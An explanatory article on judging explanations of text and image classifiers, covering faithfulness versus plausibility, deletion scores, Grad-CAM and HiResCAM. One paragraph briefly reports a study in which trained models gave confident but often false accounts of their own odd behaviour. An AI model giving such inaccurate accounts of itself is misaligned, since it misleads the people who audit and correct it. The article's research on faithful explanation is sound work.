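# Explaining text classifiers to people: heat maps, highlighted words and decision trees

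## What counts as a good explanation of a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text. Mail services use text classifiers to catch spam, online platforms use them to find abusive posts, and researchers often use film reviews, to be labelled positive or negative, as a convenient test case. Modern text classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted by training on labelled examples. The labels are often right, but nobody can tell from the numbers why a text received a particular label, so a field of research has developed around methods that give people some explanation.

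People want explanations of a text classifier's decisions for different reasons. An engineer is looking for faults, a moderator wants to know whether to overrule the classifier, and the writer of a rejected post may want grounds for an appeal. Explanation methods can also contradict each other by picking out different words in the same review. It is hard to decide what makes an explanation good, but we have to do so before we can ask which method is best.

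### How a review becomes a label

A classifier might be given this short review: "The plot is thin and the middle hour drags, but the two leads are wonderful and I left the cinema happy." It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token (768 numbers in the basic version of BERT, a 2018 language model used in many experiments in this field). The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list for every token and mixes in information from the other tokens, so near the top of the stack the numbers for "thin" also depend on "plot" and on the later "but".

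At the end the network condenses everything into one list of numbers, multiplies that list by a set of weights for each label, and adds up the products. The sum is the class score, or logit, for the label. Suppose the positive label gets 1.7 and the negative label gets −0.5. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(positive) = e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.90

Only the difference between the scores matters here. Add 1 to both and the probability stays at 0.90.

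Many explanation methods rely on the gradient, which is how fast a class score changes when some number inside the model changes slightly. If one number in the embedding of "wonderful" has a gradient of 0.4 for the positive score, then raising that number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.004. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that a programmer can get the gradients for every word at once with a single line of code. However, gradients describe the effect of very small changes, so they may not predict the effect of removing a word from a sentence, which is a larger change.

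### Words, paths and reasons

Explanations of a label mostly come in three forms. The most common is a set of highlighted words. A saliency method scores each token by its importance to the prediction, and a display colours the highest-scoring tokens, perhaps "wonderful" and "happy" in the review above. Bastings and Filippova recommend such scores to developers who want to know which words mattered, but concede that a bag of per-word weights is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". For example, a reader who sees "but" coloured cannot tell from the colour that the word matters because praise follows it.

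A decision tree gives a more structured explanation than a heat map or highlighted words because it shows the sequence of tests that led to a label. For example, it might test whether a review praises the acting and, if so, whether it ends on a complaint. When the tree is itself the classifier, these tests are the computation that produced the label. A tree built to imitate a neural network explains the network only to the extent that the imitation is accurate. The usual check is fidelity, the share of texts on which the tree and the network give the same label. Even a tree with perfect fidelity may not show how the network works, since two programs can agree on every label but compute them differently.

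An explanation can also be a written reason, such as "The reviewer dislikes the plot but ends on warm praise." This form is the easiest to read but also the easiest to fake, because a separate program trained on human-written explanations can produce such a sentence without any access to the classifier's workings.

### What to ask of an explanation

Most of this literature is organised around the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's real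 reasons. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation. Two common practices, asking readers whether the highlights look sensible and comparing the highlights with words that human annotators marked, therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to tests of whether explanations help people perform a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust labels with highlighted commas and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not explain the classifier's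 decisions. They admit that the case is extreme, but any correlation between sensible-looking explanations and correct labels will produce some of the same effect.

Another criterion, which researchers call simulatability, is whether a person can predict the model's output from the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This is a poor rule for a chatbot to follow, but if true, it is an excellent explanation, because an auditor can use it to predict both needless refusals and failures to refuse harmful prompts. For the film review, the equivalent test would be whether a person can predict what happens to the label if "happy" becomes "early".

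An explanation should also separate one class from another, a requirement shared by the designers of Grad-CAM, a method for drawing heat maps over images. This matters for text because a word can raise the scores of both labels by the same large amount without changing the probability of either. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) measures a related property. It computes each word's importance separately for every label, takes the differences between labels, and tests how well those differences predict the classifier's probability for its chosen label. When the classifier is confident, the words should favour one label strongly over the others.

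Finally, a good explanation has to be short enough for people to read. The film reviews in the study by Atanasova and colleagues average about 835 tokens, of which human annotators marked about 56. An explanation that scored every token would be complete, but it would help hardly anyone.

These demands conflict, and designing the method more carefully will not always reconcile them. If a classifier depends on a silly cue, such as the name of a particular studio, a faithful explanation will look silly. Brevity also reduces faithfulness. Because an explanation is shorter than the computation it stands for, it must lose information, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, and it will be wrong on some inputs.

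An explanation can also be too short to help with prediction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this on three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A larger model was given a question, the small model's answer and a new question about the same passage, and had to predict the small model's next answer, first without an explanation and then with one. Over 1,204 pairs of questions, naming the single most important word barely changed the larger model's accuracy (by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points). Quoting the most important sentence added 10 to 17 points, but when another model rewrote the key evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain fell to about 2 points. The small models' own step-by-step reasoning helped most, adding 18 to 24 points.

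That last figure overstates how much the predictor learned about the model, because most of the benefit remained when Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by about 18. Much of what the predictor learned was evidently about the passage. The predictor was also a machine, and the task was question answering, so these results only hint at how much explanations would help people predict film-review labels. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same kind of test on models' accounts of their own odd behaviour and found that the accounts didn't help predictors. After extra training, the models wrote more specific accounts, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones because the confident details were often false.

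Which criterion matters most depends on who the explanation is for. Bastings and Filippova complain that papers seldom name the intended user. They argue that a developer needs faithfulness and can tolerate an ugly explanation, while a user with another goal may be well served by something else. Chaszczewicz (2023) goes further in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. After tracing methods for images, text and graphs from early promise to contradictory evaluations, she concludes that none of them is a reliable explainer independently of the task.

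### Two deletion scores

If people cannot judge faithfulness, it has to be tested on the model itself. The usual idea is that if the highlighted words drove the prediction, removing them should change it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text collections in which people had marked the supporting evidence, turned this idea into the two formulas that most later work uses. Both concern the rationale, which here means the words that the explanation offers as grounds for the prediction, and use the probability p of the label that the classifier chose for the full text.

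comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Return to the review, with "wonderful" and "happy" as the rationale and some invented figures. The classifier gives the positive label 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 when the two words are missing, and 0.80 when it receives only those two words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A high comprehensiveness is good, because the prediction collapsed without the words. For sufficiency a low number is good, because the words alone nearly restored the prediction. (Some later papers subtract the sufficiency difference from 1 so that higher is better, which is a trap for anyone comparing tables.)

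Sufficiency and comprehensiveness reveal different faults. If the method had highlighted only "wonderful", that word might do well by itself, with a sufficiency near 0.12. Deleting it would leave "happy", which would keep the probability high, so comprehensiveness would be perhaps 0.10. The rationale would be enough for the label but would not contain all the evidence for it. A method that highlights the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency of zero but explains nothing, so any comparison has to keep the length of the rationales fixed. DeYoung and colleagues either cut each method off at the average length of the human rationales or average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. They also report scores for random highlighting as a baseline.

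Their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews show that plausibility and these scores can differ widely. Attention here means the weights the network uses to mix information between tokens. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text.

| Method | Agreement with human highlights (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
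|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME has the best deletion scores, but its agreement with people is barely above chance. Attention has the highest agreement with people and the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. The deletion test favors LIME, because LIME learns from altered copies of the text and the test also uses altered copies.

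### The trouble with texts full of holes

Deleting the rationale from the example leaves "The plot is thin and the middle hour drags, but the two leads are and I left the cinema." Keeping only the rationale leaves "wonderful happy". No reviewer writes like this, and the training data contained nothing similar, so these inputs are called out-of-distribution. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35, part of the fall may occur because the input is strange. This is the main objection to deletion tests.

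Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, replaced every token of their test texts with a blank marker, leaving only the length. A sensible classifier would then predict the most common label. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way did worse than that, so their predictions on blanked texts were not something they had learned from the data.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject the usual form of the objection. They say that, for a single trained model, the probability undoubtedly fell because somebody replaced the words. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training. That seems right, and a defender of deletion tests could rely on this argument alone.

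People who see that a word scored as important assume that the model learned from its training data to treat the word as evidence. Hase and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a label, the tester replaces the word with a blank marker and compares the model's outputs on the two. Because the blank never occurred in training, the model's output on it depends largely on the starting weights and other arbitrary details of the set-up. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

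Their remedy is to train the classifier on each batch of examples twice, once whole and once with most of the tokens removed at random, keeping the same labels. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points. Some deletion scores changed a great deal. With the best rationales found by a random search, comprehensiveness on a set of yes-or-no questions dropped from about 56 to 32 on a scale of 100. On a set of sentence pairs, it fell only from 87 to 85, but sufficiency worsened from about −2 to 15.

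Hase and colleagues consider the worse scores more trustworthy because unfamiliar inputs make it easy to push a probability to 0 or 1. But a model trained on texts with most of the words removed has also learned to use whatever is left, so it may truly depend less on any particular words. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. It does show that a comprehensiveness score from an ordinarily trained model may depend a good deal on the gaps left by the removed words.

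Madsen and colleagues developed the remedy further. They leave half of each training batch whole and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. Across 16 datasets they found no loss of normal performance, and a statistical test on the network's internal numbers generally no longer flagged masked texts as unlike the training data. This is probably the cleanest answer to the objection for people who train their own classifier, but people who have to explain a finished one cannot use it. The older alternative, deleting the important words from the whole dataset and training a new model on what remains, has worse faults, which Madsen and colleagues list: it takes a lot of computation, the pattern of deletions can leak the correct label, and the model tested is not the one that needed explaining.

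Other responses to this problem keep the model unchanged and edit the text differently. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses an editing program to replace the important words with natural alternatives, after finding that texts with erased or masked words were often out of distribution for the language model under study. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) perturbs each token according to its importance score instead of fully keeping or removing it. This softer editing introduces its own bias, because attribution methods distribute their scores differently and so remove different amounts of information.

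A comparison with chance helps more than any of these and takes little work. A random set of the same number of words leaves just as many gaps in the text, so a rationale that beats it has probably done more than break the grammar. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) bases its whole test on this comparison and runs it with two kinds of edit. In its example, the phrase is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and the rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". If the tester deletes the other words, the rationale beats 92 per cent of random choices and counts as faithful. If the tester instead replaces them with stray words from other reviews, giving "gorgeous a seductive an", the rationale beats only 68 per cent, a bigger drop than one would expect if faithfulness were a fixed property of the rationale.

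The same thing happened in their experiments on seven modest-sized language models. In the worst case, a model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores beat 86 per cent of random choices under deletion but only 43 per cent under filling. Switching between the two edits changed whether 5 of 28 such results counted as positive evidence. Deletion usually gave the higher figure on short texts, while filling usually did on long film reviews. The highlighted words did worse than random ones in nearly a third of the English deletion tests, which raw deletion scores would not have shown.

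Deletion tests are still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relies on them and extends them from single tokens to pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans.

### One word, several measurements

The choice of edit is only one way in which two reports of "faithfulness" can differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of an input, say outright that researchers have measured faithfulness in several inequivalent ways. The main tests in their survey, with the weakness they assign to each, include these:

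| Test | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Change in the prediction when the top words go, or when only they stay | Altered texts are unlike real ones |
| Completeness | Whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction | Some methods pass by construction |
| Infidelity | Squared error between the change the scores predict and the actual change | Depends on which changes the tester tries |
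| Remove and retrain | Accuracy of a new model trained without the top words | Very expensive |
| Randomisation checks | Whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are scrambled | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Planted shortcut | Whether the scores find a cue that the tester hid in the training data | The planted cue must resemble the fault one is looking for |

An explanation can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the reference for the film review is an empty text with a positive probability of 0.50, which leaves a difference of 0.40 to explain. An explanation that gives the entire 0.40 to the opening word "The" and zero to every other word satisfies completeness exactly, even though deleting "The" would presumably change nothing. If a method ranks the words well and all its scores are then multiplied by ten, the ranking stays the same, so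 comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not change, but infidelity becomes much worse. The original scores of 0.30 for "wonderful" and 0.15 for "happy" predicted a fall of 0.45, where the real fall was 0.55. The inflated scores predict a fall of 4.5, which is impossible for a probability.

These are toy cases, but Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work on images in which popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, and a method ranked at the top by one measure was often ranked at the bottom by another. The definition of faithfulness is also unsettled. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) now require both that an explanation predict the effect of an edit and that the model's training have covered edits of that kind. Most of the tests in the table are not designed to meet this standard.

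Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that attempts to find a completely faithful method would keep failing, because a critic can always find some input on which the explanation doesn't match the model's behaviour. They proposed judging whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of inputs. Basu and Chakraborty's results show that the judgement also depends on how the tester edits the text. A comprehensiveness of 0.55 means little unless the reader knows what replaced the missing words and what score removing random words would have given.

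## How Grad-CAM explains an image classifier, and where it misleads

Grad-CAM draws a heat map over a picture to show which regions counted towards an image classifier's label. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers. It remains the most widely used explanation method for them, according to *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026). Researchers have since tried it on text, but it is easier to follow on images, where people can see at once whether the heat falls on the object. Several experiments have shown how that first impression can be wrong.

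### Why a convolutional network keeps track of place

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, perhaps three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high numbers wherever the image matched the filter. If a filter responds to vertical edges, its feature map shows where they are in the image. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or stripes. Later layers respond to larger things, such as ears or wheels.

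The network shrinks the maps between some layers, usually by keeping only the largest number in each small square. This loses detail but keeps the arrangement, so the top left cell of the last map still describes the top left of the picture. VGG-16, a 2014 network that appears in many of the experiments below, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into maps of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Pixels outside that square also affect the cell, because every filter uses neighbouring cells.

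After the last convolutional layer, VGG-16 puts the values from all its maps into one list and passes them through fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, so the values no longer correspond to particular places in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore take their heat map from the last convolutional layer, which still has a grid and is late enough in the network to respond to parts of objects. The earlier the layer they used, the less accurately the heat maps located objects.

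### From gradients to a heat map

Suppose a network labels a photograph "tiger cat". Grad-CAM takes the class score for that label and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. It then averages the gradients over all the cells of a map to get a single weight for the map:

weight of map k = average, over all cells of map k, of the gradient of the class score

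Selvaraju and colleagues treat this weight as the importance of map k for the label. The next step multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative sums with zero:

heat map = max(0, weight 1 × map 1 + weight 2 × map 2 + …)

Finally, the program enlarges this small grid to the size of the image, blending between cells, and lays it over the image in colour.

Here is a made-up network with only two feature maps of two by two cells. The brackets give the top row first.

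map 1 = [[2, 0], [0, 2]], with gradients [[3, 0], [0, −1]]

map 2 = [[0, 4], [0, 0]], with gradients of −0.25 in every cell

The gradients average (3 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 for map 1 and −0.25 for map 2. The weighted sum is 0.5 × [[2, 0], [0, 2]] − 0.25 × [[0, 4], [0, 0]] = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]. Replacing the negative number with zero gives the heat map [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which marks the top left and bottom right corners as equally important.

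Grad-CAM removes negative values from its heat maps because, according to Selvaraju and colleagues, they probably mark regions that belong to other classes. When the researchers kept those values, the maps' failure rate in locating objects rose from about 60 to 75 per cent. Grad-CAM computes its gradients from the score for one class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets a different heat map for each animal. The method is also fast, because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

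Grad-CAM extends an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2016. CAM works only on networks with a particular ending. These networks average each of the last feature maps down to one number, multiply the averages by a set of weights for each label, and add up the products:

score = w1 × average of map 1 + w2 × average of map 2 + …

The order of averaging and weighted summing doesn't matter, so computing w1 × map 1 + w2 × map 2 + … at every cell and then averaging over the cells gives the same score. The grid of weighted sums is the CAM heat map, and it divides the score exactly among the positions.

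In a network of this kind, with Z cells in each map, raising any cell of map k by 1 raises the score by w_k / Z. The gradient is the same everywhere in the map, so averaging it changes nothing. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights divided by Z, and rescaling the colours removes the difference. Grad-CAM also works on networks with other endings, such as VGG-16. To use CAM on VGG-16, an engineer has to replace the final layers and retrain the network, which raised the share of wrong labels from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent in the version that Selvaraju and colleagues compared.

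Grad-CAM's heat map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is too coarse to show a cat's stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined it with guided backpropagation, an older method that computes a gradient for every pixel but discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Guided backpropagation shows sharp outlines and textures, but its picture for "cat" is almost the same as its picture for "dog". Multiplying that picture by the heat map, pixel by pixel, gives Guided Grad-CAM, which shows fine detail only where the heat map has high values. Most of the early evidence from people concerns this combined version, so it has to be distinguished from plain Grad-CAM.

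### The evidence from 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether the heat maps locate objects. For each photograph in an ImageNet competition, they kept the part of the map above 15 per cent of its highest value, drew a box around the largest connected region, and compared it with a box drawn by people. The network was not trained on any boxes. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had an error rate of 56.5 per cent, against 57.2 for CAM and 61.1 for a method based on pixel gradients. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM (45.1 against 46.4). The competition required a correct label as well as a good box, so CAM's higher error with one guess may partly reflect the weaker classifier it needs.

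These figures show that a classifier trained only on labels contains useful information about where objects are, but a heat map can mark the object without being faithful to the classifier. In one of the paper's variations, ignoring the signs of the gradients reduced the error by about 1.5 points, although Selvaraju and colleagues thought the maps looked a bit worse. They pointed out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class. A method that mixes evidence for and against a label does well on this test as long as all the evidence lies on the same object.

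Grad-CAM's developers tested faithfulness by occlusion. They covered one patch of an image at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether each method ranked the patches in a similar order. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided backpropagation.

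Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods, and the ranking supports them. But its correlation with the occlusion maps, 0.254, is weak. If occlusion is a good reference, Grad-CAM's ordering of the regions mostly reflects something other than their effect on the classifier's output. Occlusion also has arbitrary settings, such as patch size, that change the map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists the same difficulty for deletion tests on images, whose results depend on the size of the regions removed, what replaces them, and whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one.

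In their first study with people, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether a visualisation shows which class it is for. They chose photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, made a visualisation for one of them, and asked 43 paid online workers which of the two it depicted. They collected nine answers for each visualisation, across 90 pairs of image and class. Workers named the right class 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation. The gain of nearly 17 points is large, but workers were still wrong almost four times in ten with Guided Grad-CAM, when guessing would be wrong about half the time.

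In the second study, on trust, Selvaraju and colleagues compared VGG-16 with the older and less accurate AlexNet, using only images that both networks had labelled correctly. They showed 54 workers a visualisation from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2 where positive numbers favour VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers could therefore pick out the better network from the pictures alone, but most of their preference for it appeared without Grad-CAM.

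In the paper's best-known result, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to debug a VGG-16 network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training data were the top 250 pictures for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on further pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy on the test set was only 82 per cent. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The network had learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. Selvaraju and colleagues added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training data, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90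 per cent on a more balanced test set. Its heat maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

This is a good use of a heat map, and rebalancing the data evidently helped. But the map only showed that something about the face mattered. People had to guess that it was gender, and they could check that guess against the network's mistakes and the make-up of the data. Engineers given only the list of mistakes might also have found the same remedy, but there was no such comparison group.

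Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat, too slightly for people to notice, so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet Grad-CAM's heat map for "boxer" still fell neatly on the dog. They present this as robustness, but it also shows a limit of the display. The program scales each map's colours to that map's own highest value, so a class that the network has practically ruled out can get as bright and tidy a map as the class it chose.

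### A corner that lowered the score

Grad-CAM's most serious flaw comes from the averaging step. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), Draelos and Carin point out that a single weight per map can only strengthen, weaken or invert the whole map. If a feature counts in favour of a label in one part of the image and against it in another, the average hides the difference.

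This happened in the small example above, where map 1 had a gradient of 3 in the top left and −1 in the bottom right. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the map's average, then adds the maps together. The table shows both sums before the negative values are removed.

| Cell | Map 1 × its gradient | Map 2 × its gradient | HiResCAM sum | Grad-CAM sum |
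|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 × −0.25 = −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 × −1 = −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

HiResCAM's heat map is [[6, 0], [0, 0]], while Grad-CAM's is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Grad-CAM highlights the bottom-right corner, which lowered the score. If the network's last step is a plain weighted sum, erasing that corner would raise the score by 2, whereas a reader of the heat map would expect the score to fall.

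A network can easily learn such a pattern, because a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position. For example, map 1 might respond to stripes, and in the training photographs, stripes near the top may usually have belonged to cats and stripes near the bottom to rugs.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM avoids the error under certain conditions. Take a network whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer:

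score = bias + sum, over all cells of all maps, of (weight of the cell × value of the cell)

The gradient for a cell is then its weight. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient by the cell's value, which gives the exact amount that the cell added to the score. The amounts in the example are 6, −1, 0 and −2, and they add up to 3, which is the score minus the bias. Grad-CAM's four sums add up to 1 and do not correspond to any part of the calculation.

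HiResCAM's guarantee holds only when the method is applied to the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows. With more fully connected layers, the gradient again describes only the effect of small changes. VGG-16, the network that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, has three, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee on it. Popular networks such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each map before the final layer, as CAM requires. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heat map at the last convolutional layer of these networks, so Grad-CAM's flaw does not arise there. For their own experiments, they had to build versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the averaging.

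Anyone who uses Grad-CAM therefore needs to know what the network's final layers are. The objection to averaging does not apply to an ordinary ResNet. For a network that flattens its maps into one final layer, HiResCAM is provably better. For other networks, there is no proof either way, and Draelos and Carin recommend choosing a network with suitable final layers when the explanation has to be trustworthy. Even the exact version explains only one label's score, so it can highlight a region that raised a rival label's score just as much.

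Draelos and Carin also asked 42 online workers to compare heat maps from the two methods for 250 pairs of image and class, and collected 3,750 answers. For most classes, workers found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, workers chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused on the sofa in 80 per cent of answers and HiResCAM's in 13 per cent. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped somewhat better with the outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8 out of 100 against HiResCAM's 29.1 for one of the two networks.

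So the method with the mathematical guarantee looked worse to people and did worse on overlap. Draelos and Carin argue that this is to be expected when a network relies on only part of an object or on its surroundings, for example when it recognises trains by the tracks. They conclude that overlap with the object cannot show whether an explanation is correct, as Jacovi and Goldberg do for overlap with words that people have marked. This limit also applies to the 2016 localisation results. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the many methods descended from CAM, similarly warns that explaining a classifier faithfully is different from outlining objects, even if both produce a heat map.

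Draelos and Carin applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a network that finds abnormalities in chest scans. In their examples of two lung conditions, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heat map might reject a network that was basing its predictions on the right organ.

### Heat in a part of the image the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, devised a more direct test. They built a network similar to VGG-16 and permanently zeroed the weights connecting the lower rows of the last feature maps to the rest of the network, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, about 24 per cent of the picture, could not affect the label. The network still labelled 66.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 71.5 per cent for a version without the block.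 Any heat in the blocked strip is an error, so the test doesn't depend on a judgement about what a good explanation looks like.

They then made 200 test images with one animal above another of the same kind, half by joining photographs and half with an image generator, so that the strip always contained something the network would normally respond to. They measured the error by dividing the size of the heat map within the strip by its size over the whole image, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. An even heat map would score about 49 per cent, and a correct one would score zero. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 per cent on the joined photographs and 21.6 per cent on the generated images. Six other methods in the family, including three that use no gradients, also put heat in the strip, but HiResCAM scored exactly zero.

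The cause is again that Grad-CAM gives each map a single weight. The upper part of a map makes that weight positive, so Grad-CAM highlights everything in the map, including the part that the network ignores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified network with random starting weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM on average puts positive heat wherever the blocked part of the image contains any activity.

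HiResCAM had a different fault in the same test. It blanked the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per cent had no effect on the label. The blank area corresponds to the cells whose weights were zero when the program enlarges the map. But pixels in the upper part of that area still affect the label, because the filters carry their influence into cells higher up. Draelos and Carin prove their guarantee for the cells of the last feature map. Each cell draws on a much wider area of the image than the square it covers in the display, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the pixels that people see coloured.

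### Scrambling the network

The blocked strip tests whether a heat map highlights the wrong place. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the heat map depends on what the network has learned. A method that gives the same heat map for a trained network and one with scrambled weights cannot help people find faults in the trained network.

The first test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and redrew the explanation at each stage. For a large ImageNet classifier this took 17 stages. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. It then compared the explanations from this network, which did no better than chance on new images, with those from a network trained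 on the true labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. But on one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for the ImageNet classifier stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods. This may be because coarse, smooth blobs can look fairly similar even when the order of the regions has changed.

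Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses neither training data nor a classifier, but its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. They warn that a viewer who sees the outline of a bird will readily take it as the reason for the label "bird". Part of the resemblance comes from the structure of convolutional networks. In a simple one-layer example, they show that the gradient changes at edges regardless of the filter's weights.

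These results affect the 2016 human studies because workers in both saw Guided Grad-CAM, the version that failed. The study in which workers named the class is probably still partly valid. Both conditions used outlines from guided backpropagation, so the 17-point gain must come from the heat map, which kept some outlines and hid others. But nobody in that study judged the heat maps without the outlines.

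The trust study is in more doubt. Workers who saw only guided backpropagation pictures preferred VGG-16 to AlexNet by a full point, yet in the 2018 tests this method barely responded to a network's learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues note that such pictures may still reflect the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. VGG-16 and AlexNet have different architectures, so the workers may have preferred the one that produced neater pictures. Comparing a good and a bad network with the same architecture would have settled this.

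Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, challenge the verdict on guided backpropagation, arguing that the results depend on the task. Each picture in a standard set of handwritten digits contains only the digit, so an untrained network may respond to it, and a trained network should too. The explanations for the two networks then look alike even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs, with one object in the centre, may have the same problem.

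They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, for example a cup of espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, the pictures for the trained networks marked the relevant object and clearly differed from those for the random networks, so guided backpropagation passed this test.

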